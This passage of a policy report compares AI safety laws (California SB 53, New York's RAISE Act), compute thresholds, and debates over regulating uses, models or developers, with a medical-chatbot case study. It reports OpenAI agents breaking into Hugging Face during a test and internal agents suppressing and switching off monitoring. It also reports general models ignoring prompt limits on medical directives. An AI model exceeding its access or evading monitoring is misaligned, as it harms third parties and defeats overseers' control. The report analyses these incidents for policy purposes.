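- publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, choose safeguards, use outside testers and protect unreleased models from theft
- comply with that framework and review it every year
- summarise their risk assessments in each transparency report
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their own internal use of frontier models, normally every three months
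- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company.

The act sets no minimum level of safety. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. But they must comply with their own frameworks, much as the Federal Trade Commission held Everalbum to what it had told its customers. They can change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

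A developer that writes its own rules also gets the first say on what they mean, and an early dispute was over the wording of such a promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

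The whistleblower rules protect employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger. An employee who sues and wins can recover legal fees. Engineers in other jobs must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

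Only the attorney general can enforce the publication and reporting duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, as the law firm Steptoe notes. The penalty applies only to large developers. For a company with just enough revenue to count as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the EU can fine a developer 3% of its revenue.

According to a September analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators addressed opponents' concerns about an earlier draft by dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer.

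### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The office gives the legislature only anonymised totals each year.

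California said that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet its reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definition of a reportable incident includes theft of a model or loss of control over one only if someone dies or is injured. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage.

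The remaining kind of incident, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour are excluded. The July agents were in a security test, though not one meant to make them attack another company. OpenAI's later disclosure seems to fit this definition better. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed a report about this, because the act exempts such reports from public-records requests.

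SB 1047 defined an incident as an event that increased the risk of critical harm, so it might have covered the break-in. Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train. It banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. IAPP puts the bill's maximum penalties at $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

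Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and now uses a revenue test to decide which developers count as large, a change that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as narrowing the law.

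| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ training operations | The same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
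| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None of its own |

The new office may matter more than the shorter deadline. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the office can write further rules, a power California gave no one in full. The Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to requesting confidential records from companies.

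Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), also says that if an unrelated company has modified a model that is later involved in an incident, the original developer may state in its report what it does not know. Illinois has since passed a similar law.

### What survived from the earlier rules

SB 53's publication requirement came directly from the earlier tools, and the act accepts a system card in place of its transparency report if the card contains the required information. Like Canada's directive, the act has organisations assess their own risks. In Canada, officials' answers produce a score that determines which safeguards are compulsory, whereas a Californian company's framework includes only the safeguards the company chose. Companies send summaries of internal risk to the state in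 confidence, as Chinese companies send self-assessments to the Cyberspace Administration.

Earlier laws also set reporting deadlines. Colorado's first AI act gave developers 90 days to report discrimination, and New York's 72-hour deadline matches the GDPR's for telling regulators about a data breach.

Neither state's law singles out specific uses of a model or requires a bias audit or an assessment of the effects on particular groups of people. If a model wrongly rejected 100,000 job applicants because of their race, that would not count as a catastrophic risk, however large the model, because nobody would die and no property would be damaged. Neither law would give the applicants a right to notice, an explanation or an appeal. A developer must list its model's intended uses, but no other duty depends on the list.

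### The evidence against 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had stayed under the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which cites a clarification on X. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so read literally, it does not cover most of these models. A commenter on the post pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions and guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more.

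If the guess is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer, but many of its strong models fall below the threshold for frontier models.

As algorithms improve, California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations will probably miss a growing number of capable models. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains in capability to better algorithms. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need only 5 × 10²⁵ two years later, well below the threshold. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the EU's own, lower threshold, but California has no such power.

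California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on the definitions every year, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department's criteria include whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. A count of operations does well on the first criterion because a company plans its computation in advance, but Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests that it does badly on the second.

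His article was mainly about a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories agree not to go below set levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a legislature that replaced the compute threshold with a loss threshold would miss abilities, such as writing code, that a model gained at that stage.

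### Covering the company instead of the product

The EU's act exempts research on a model before it reaches the market, and China's registry covers services for the public. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires a large developer's framework to address the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. OpenAI's agents demonstrated these risks in 2026, and a law about products on sale would have covered little of what happened.

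Customers have no duties under SB 53, and a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself. The Denver landlord and the property company that adapts a model are therefore both outside the law. This avoids Colorado's problem of asking people to document software they did not build.

Because of the revenue test, a new laboratory with billions from investors but few sales could train a very large model without publishing a framework or reporting on its internal use. It would still have to produce the short transparency report and the incident reports, but the act sets no civil penalty for leaving them out.

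SB 53 selects developers by company but applies nearly every duty to their "frontier models", so coverage still depends largely on the compute threshold. Legislators could have required large frontier developers' frameworks to cover every model they train, which would have included the smaller Claude models along with many harmless ones.

### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports his two main claims, that OpenAI is a public nuisance because it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. He wants the court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he considers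 risky. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that his office, which began investigating after the attack, calls it "entirely foreseeable".

OpenAI responded that the state had singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The company said it had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Public nuisance is an old, technology-neutral doctrine about conduct that interferes with rights everyone shares, such as the use of a road or river. It applies regardless of how much computation went into training a model, and the harm can be far smaller than SB 53's $1 billion. OpenAI can reply that the agents broke into one private company, which wronged that company and not the public. Bonta answers that the same practices put critical infrastructure at risk, so much of the outcome will depend on how far a court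 accepts risk as harm.

Lawsuits are also slow. California cities and counties sued makers of lead paint for public nuisance in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019. OpenAI may replace the models in this case many times before a judge rules on them.

### Audits, shutdowns and caps

Newsom's government has moved towards the bill he vetoed. In September 2026 he signed an executive order asking for advice on independent checks and emergency shutdowns. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarises two new laws that the order told agencies to implement faster. SB 813 creates state-approved organisations that developers may hire to check their models, and such a check counts as evidence, though not proof, in a later lawsuit. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence, from 2029. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.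 By contrast, New York City required audits of hiring software first and discovered later that some auditors might not be independent.

The recommendations came out two days after the lawsuit. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and use. It could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 would have required only that developers be able to shut their models down. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

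Bonta and Senator Josh Becker then introduced a bill to cap the share of computing power that laboratories may use for recursive self-improvement. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, that outsiders would verify their monthly safety reports, and that the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. Because the caps would limit a share of each company's computing power, they would apply no matter how few operations it took to train any one model.

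### Federal attempts to override the states

Opponents of state laws argue that a model is the same product everywhere and that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order relies mainly on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding.

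The federal government needs an act of Congress or a court ruling to cancel a state law; an executive order is not enough. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state rules on AI development, but Congress had not done so by 18 November, when Newsom complained that Washington had created no meaningful oversight. No court has ruled on the Justice Department's challenge to Colorado's act. Moses counts California's laws among the targets of the department's task force on state AI laws.

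A challenge to SB 53 would probably rely on free speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had likely violated the First Amendment by making social networks report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. A safety framework contains more factual information than those reports, but it also contains a company's opinions about risk.

The complaint about fifty sets of rules is weaker now that New York has adopted California's definitions. New York's office may also accept federal standards for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Such laws have some conservative support too. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes this fast.

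California has overridden its own cities in the same way. SB 53 cancels any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco could ban its police from using face recognition, but it cannot regulate how OpenAI, which is based there, contains its agents.

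## Whether rules should attach to uses, models or developers

Legislators have attached rules to uses, models and developers. Colorado regulates the use of AI in decisions about people, the EU regulates both uses and models, and California regulates the companies that train the largest models. Scholars also disagree widely about which target suits foundation models.

### The argument against relying on use rules

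The argument that application-specific rules, such as New York's hiring law, fit foundation models badly has four premises:

- Legislators cannot list a general model's uses in advance.
- The developer controls things the deployer cannot see.
- One flaw in a model spreads to every product built on it.
- Some harms happen without any regulated deployer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that legislators cannot foresee what increasingly capable models will do, and that a list of regulated uses broad enough to be safe also covers trivial ones. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that resembled Colorado's first AI act. It would have required impact assessments for AI decisions that could materially affect someone's access to work, credit or similar opportunities. A company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had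 to assess the platform's algorithm, because the algorithm determined who saw the advertisement.

This argument works better against lists of products and tasks than against lists of decisions. Hiring, lending and housing mattered to legislators before foundation models and still do. Narrower wording, such as Colorado's test that a tool must "materially influence" a decision, would probably exclude the advertisement. A list of decisions fails mainly when nobody notices that a decision is being made, such as when an email agent starts sorting job applications on its own.

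The developer controls things the deployer cannot see, including the training data and the timing of updates. But the deployer knows things the developer doesn't, such as what a job requires and how much weight recruiters give a score. Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests showed that details from the employer can change a model's bias, and a developer testing its model without those details would miss this. So there is a good case for requiring developers to share information and warn deployers of updates, and a weaker one for holding them responsible for every result.

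Flaws that could spread include a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards and malicious text planted in the training data. Individual deployers may not notice such flaws. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 10,000 answers, and 2,000 clinics each ask it 500 questions a year. Each clinic has about a 5% chance of receiving a dangerous answer that year, but together they receive about 100. Only an organisation that sees results from many clinics could recognise the pattern. Some flaws depend on the prompt and so spread unevenly. Repairs spread too, and a developer can often fix a flaw once that thousands of deployers would otherwise each have to work around.

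A person who asks a chat assistant to write malware is not a deployer under most of these laws, and neither is a parent who asks about a child's medicine. No customer deployed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Defenders of use rules can reply that hacking is already a crime, but criminal law does little when nobody intended the harm or the criminal is out of reach. The premise that use rules fail when there is no deployer to regulate is hard to rebut, but it covers only some harms. When a tenant or job applicant is rejected, the law can always reach the landlord or employer.

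### Why Wang and colleagues would regulate uses and consequences

Wang and colleagues accept that general models break the assumptions behind earlier rules, but conclude that the model is the wrong target. They identify four differences between general models and task-specific systems:

- **Purpose.** Tools for hiring, credit and tenant screening all help somebody make a decision, so one set of rules on fairness and explanation can cover them. A general model can do the same work but also write children's stories and computer code. The only features common to all its uses are technical ones, such as its size.
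- **Evaluation.** A test of a general model has no obvious target, and its results say little about how the model will do a particular job after somebody adapts it.
- **Legal problems.** General models raise questions that scoring tools seldom did, including copyright in their output, defamation, voice fraud and help with weapons. Each field has its own law and its own experts.
- **Responsibility.** Many organisations shape the final product. American product-liability law usually spares the maker of a sound component, but a court must be able to tell the component from the finished product, and fine-tuning changes the component itself.

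For these reasons, they expect rules on models to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They think regulators should look at a system's purpose and its effects on people, which also makes a law harder to evade. They cite the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be just as risky. Compute thresholds can miss capable models even when nobody is trying to evade them, as Anthropic's 2026 releases showed.

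Wang and colleagues still allow rules based on technical properties when three conditions hold:

1. Technology-neutral law is demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

Rules might need to prevent misuse in advance when AI could help someone make a biological weapon, because punishment afterwards would come too late. They might also require image generators to have a filter that blocks sexual images of real people, which is close to what the EU required in 2026. Another argument is that developers should not escape responsibility for harm further down the chain, because a few companies control the models, data and computing power that everyone else depends on.

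The hiring tests support what advocates of use-based rules say about evaluation, but enforcement is a harder problem for them. A rule on uses has to reach every user, and New York City could not tell which employers its hiring law covered. A rule on developers of the most capable models would have to reach far fewer companies.

### Safety outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a related argument about misuse of AI in *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link, may look like any other email about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. A model could avoid ever writing a phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all. Similarly, most questions a would-be bioterrorist asks are ordinary questions about biology.

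They would therefore put most defences where attackers use the model's output. Email scanners, for example, already block phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. They also want companies that host models to monitor accounts and report misuse, because hundreds of requests from one account reveal more than any single request.

Wang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to biological weapons. An attacker must go from an idea to a genome to a living organism, then grow, test and release it. AI may shorten the early steps, but governments can still screen orders for biological materials and license laboratories. They warn that this protection weakens if AI makes it possible to build weapons from unregulated materials.

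Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its setting. Narayanan and Kapoor also make exceptions, including for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They say their argument applies mostly to misuse and less strongly to accidents.

Since 2024, agents have made the argument apply to still fewer cases. An agent that chooses the victim, builds the fake web page, sends the email and empties the bank account has much of the context that the email-writing model lacked. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no malicious user. Defences outside the model would still have helped there, but so would changing the model's own behaviour.

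### Licensing the models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, made an early and influential case for rules on the most capable models. Its 24 authors included people from universities, research centres, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to stop misuse of a released model, and that the abilities spread as others copy or steal the model. By the time a regulator sees a harmful use, it may be too late to withdraw the model.

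They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report so that governments know what companies are building, and powers to enforce the standards, possibly by requiring a licence to release a frontier model. The standards would cover risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny and continued monitoring.

Critics can answer that licensing works only as well as the tests it relies on. Wang and colleagues make this objection to California's vetoed SB 1047, which they say would have judged harm without considering how people use a model. The objection is weaker for weapons than for hiring. Whether a hiring model is fair depends on the job and the applicants, but if a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, knowing that it will be released to the public is enough to judge the danger. Licences might also protect large companies from smaller rivals that cannot afford to comply,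 and some of the people who wrote the proposal worked for large companies.

On biological weapons the two positions are close, because Wang and colleagues' conditions could permit a rule on models. They differ over how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Wang and colleagues want the harm to be plausible and evidence-based, while Anderljung and colleagues stress that the model may already be public by the time the evidence is clear.

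### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan also want to act before harm occurs, but object to basing the law on a property of the model. It is unclear whether a compute threshold counts failed training runs or the computation used to generate training data. Many small models working together may do what one large model does. A law triggered by dangerous abilities would give companies a reason not to look for them. Other dangers come from the company itself, such as poor protection of a secret algorithm or an employee who sabotages its safety systems.

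Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on developing general AI. They think AI services are more like banking than like drugs. American regulators supervise the whole bank because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight. The government can approve a drug as a product because a finished drug seldom becomes more dangerous through something its maker does later.

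Attaching rules to developers also avoids the question of when an updated model counts as a new one. A company could report regularly on new abilities in anything it is training, storing or offering to customers, and report major decisions in between.

Ball and Ramakrishnan had described a mixture of model and company rules as a possible intermediate step. California's SB 53, signed less than three months after their proposal, resembles that mixture. Their spending test would also cover well-funded laboratories with few sales, which SB 53 mostly misses.

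A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few companies. They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may become cheap enough for small developers, a problem that better algorithms make more pressing. They concede that "we do not have any very good answer" for systems behind the frontier, though they think society should strengthen critical infrastructure.

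Regulating the company also does not settle how strict the duties should be. In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, ARI, an American advocacy group, objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own commitments or worked around them. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open how strict the rules should be, with options ranging from disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear plants. Their proposal also excludes systems that do one task, so it would not help someone whom a scoring tool wrongly rejects.

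### A medical chatbot under American law

Medical advice is a hard case for all three approaches. A wrong answer can kill a patient without being a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it, and there is often no business between the developer and the person asking.

Under American law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intent mainly by the maker's claims. Developers of general chat assistants usually state that their products are not for medical advice, so the FDA does not treat them as devices. The same model becomes a device if a company sells it to patients as a diagnostic tool. The UK's medicines regulator took a similar view in its MedRegs blog post *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), writing that general models are unlikely to qualify if their developers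 make no medical claims.

In 2016 Congress excluded some software for professionals from the definition of a device. The software must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart trace.
- It works with medical information.
- It supports a health professional or gives that person recommendations.
- It explains the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional can check them and need not rely mainly on the software.

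In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether general models could stay within these limits. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3 that the FDA had not authorised them as devices and that they must not give specific directives, especially in emergencies. They presented five emergencies, including cardiac arrest and stroke, five times each. GPT-4 gave device-like advice, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment, in all 25 answers, and Llama-3 did so in 13. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance to the prompt did not change these rates. Both models stayed within the limits in their final answers about preventive care.

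Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. But in their sample answers, Llama-3 recommended aspirin for a severe allergic reaction and for an opioid overdose, and aspirin is not a standard treatment for either. They tested only two models, both from 2024, and newer ones may follow instructions better. An emergency is also an awkward test, since a bystander may need to be told exactly what to do. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer cannot rely on a written instruction to keep a general model out of a legal category.

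On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its 2022 guidance, which treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain that the FDA still considers such software a device, but will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It will also leave alone a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from data such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but a program that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours still needs review. The FDA's commissioner said the guidance would promote innovation in AI, though it does not specifically mention AI.

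These distinctions suit software that performs one calculation. With a general assistant, a doctor could cross the FDA's line in one conversation by asking about a patient's long-term risk and then about the risk tonight. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators should look at what the software does, and that device law should cover chatbots that act as therapists. That would close the gap left by disclaimers, but a regulator would then have to decide how much therapy-like conversation turns a general assistant into a device.

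### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has shown how closely a government can regulate one known use. On the day the FDA published its guidance, the state announced that Doctronic, a health-technology company, could use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the United States.

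The software may renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, but not controlled substances or injections, and it cannot start a new treatment. Physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the software can act alone, and a random sample of about 10% after that, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

The state kept adjusting these conditions. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list, where it had stayed after clinical experts reviewed it. For blood thinners such as apixaban, the office wanted the software to ask about bleeding before each renewal and send any worrying answer to a physician. It also wanted Doctronic to delete the statement in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to stop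 applying a damages cap, which could be as low as $200, to the pilot's renewal decisions.

About three months into the pilot, physicians were still approving every renewal request and nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, and the office had no robust evidence of benefits. This evidence is too limited to show whether the software would be safe without a physician checking each renewal.

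In October Utah let Nolla Health's AI write initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions in advance, checks the next 400 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample.

Utah could write such detailed conditions because it knew the company, the task and the drugs. The conditions do not apply when a Utah resident asks an ordinary chat assistant whether to stop taking flecainide.

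### What each target would catch in medicine

The table compares a rule on medical uses with rules that legislators could write for models or developers.

| Situation | Rule on the use | Rule on the model | Rule on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small firm sells a chatbot that diagnoses patients | Catches it, because the firm makes a medical claim | Tests the underlying model but not the firm's product | Misses the firm, but may cover its supplier |
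| A doctor asks a general assistant how to treat a stroke | Misses the developer, though malpractice law covers the doctor | Could require tests of medical answers before release | Could require reports of harmful answers |
| A patient asks the same assistant at home | Misses it, and no professional checks the answer | Could require the same tests | Could require the same reports |
| An update makes advice on doses less accurate | Catches it only in products that the rule covers | Catches it if the update triggers new tests | Catches it if the developer must monitor its updates |
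| A small company publishes the weights of a medical model | Catches it if the company claims a medical use | Catches it only if the model meets the rule's threshold | Misses it |

California's and New York's laws on frontier developers would do little of this. The main gap is the patient who asks a model for medical advice at home. Narayanan and Kapoor say that studying models makes sense for flawed medical advice, and many medical questions have agreed answers that testers can check against. Testing a model could therefore show whether it often recommends dangerous doses.

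A test of the model would not show whether patients describe their symptoms accurately or understand the reply. A developer could learn more from its users' conversations, but only by examining some of the most private information people share. Device rules would still be necessary for companies that sell medical products, since the test would not cover their prompts, patient records or connections to pharmacies.

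### Approving models as regulators approve medicines

Some researchers would go further and require government approval before anyone can sell a foundation model. *Safe before sale* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023), which draws on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, bases its proposal on how the FDA regulates high-risk medical devices. The FDA agrees on a testing plan with the manufacturer, can inspect its data, and allows a sale only after the manufacturer has shown that the device is safe and effective. The FDA therefore does not have to wait for harm and then prove a violation.

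The institute proposes two approval stages. A regulator would review the foundation model before release, and in high-risk fields an existing agency would also review the product built on it. For example, the FDA could examine a diagnostic chatbot after another regulator had examined its model. Developers would also have to notify regulators of large training runs, accept outside audits and report incidents. Industry fees would help pay for the regulators.

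This plan combines model-level and use-level rules, which answers part of Wang and colleagues' objection. The first approval is still difficult because the FDA asks whether a treatment works for a stated condition, and a general model has no single purpose. The institute acknowledges that FDA methods mostly assess products in narrow contexts and may miss unexpected abilities. It also warns that compliance costs could favour large companies and that regulators might depend too much on the industry's expertise.

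Medicine has experience with products that have more uses than the FDA has approved. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, but companies generally may not promote it for them. That arrangement depends on a licensed doctor to decide whether the unapproved use makes sense for the patient, and a person who asks a chat assistant for advice has no doctor making that decision.

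Frequent updates are easier to manage. The FDA already lets makers of AI devices get advance approval for a defined range of changes, as *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes. A regulator of foundation models could do the same for small changes and require a new review for larger ones, although someone would have to decide which changes count as larger for a model that can do thousands of things.

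Approval before sale would also come too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) objected to treating advanced AI like an ordinary product. A regulator notified of large training runs would know that a powerful model was coming, but the notice would not make the developer's test environment secure.

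The United States may already have informal licensing. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. By contrast, a company that applies to the FDA can read the legal standard it has to meet and appeal a refusal.
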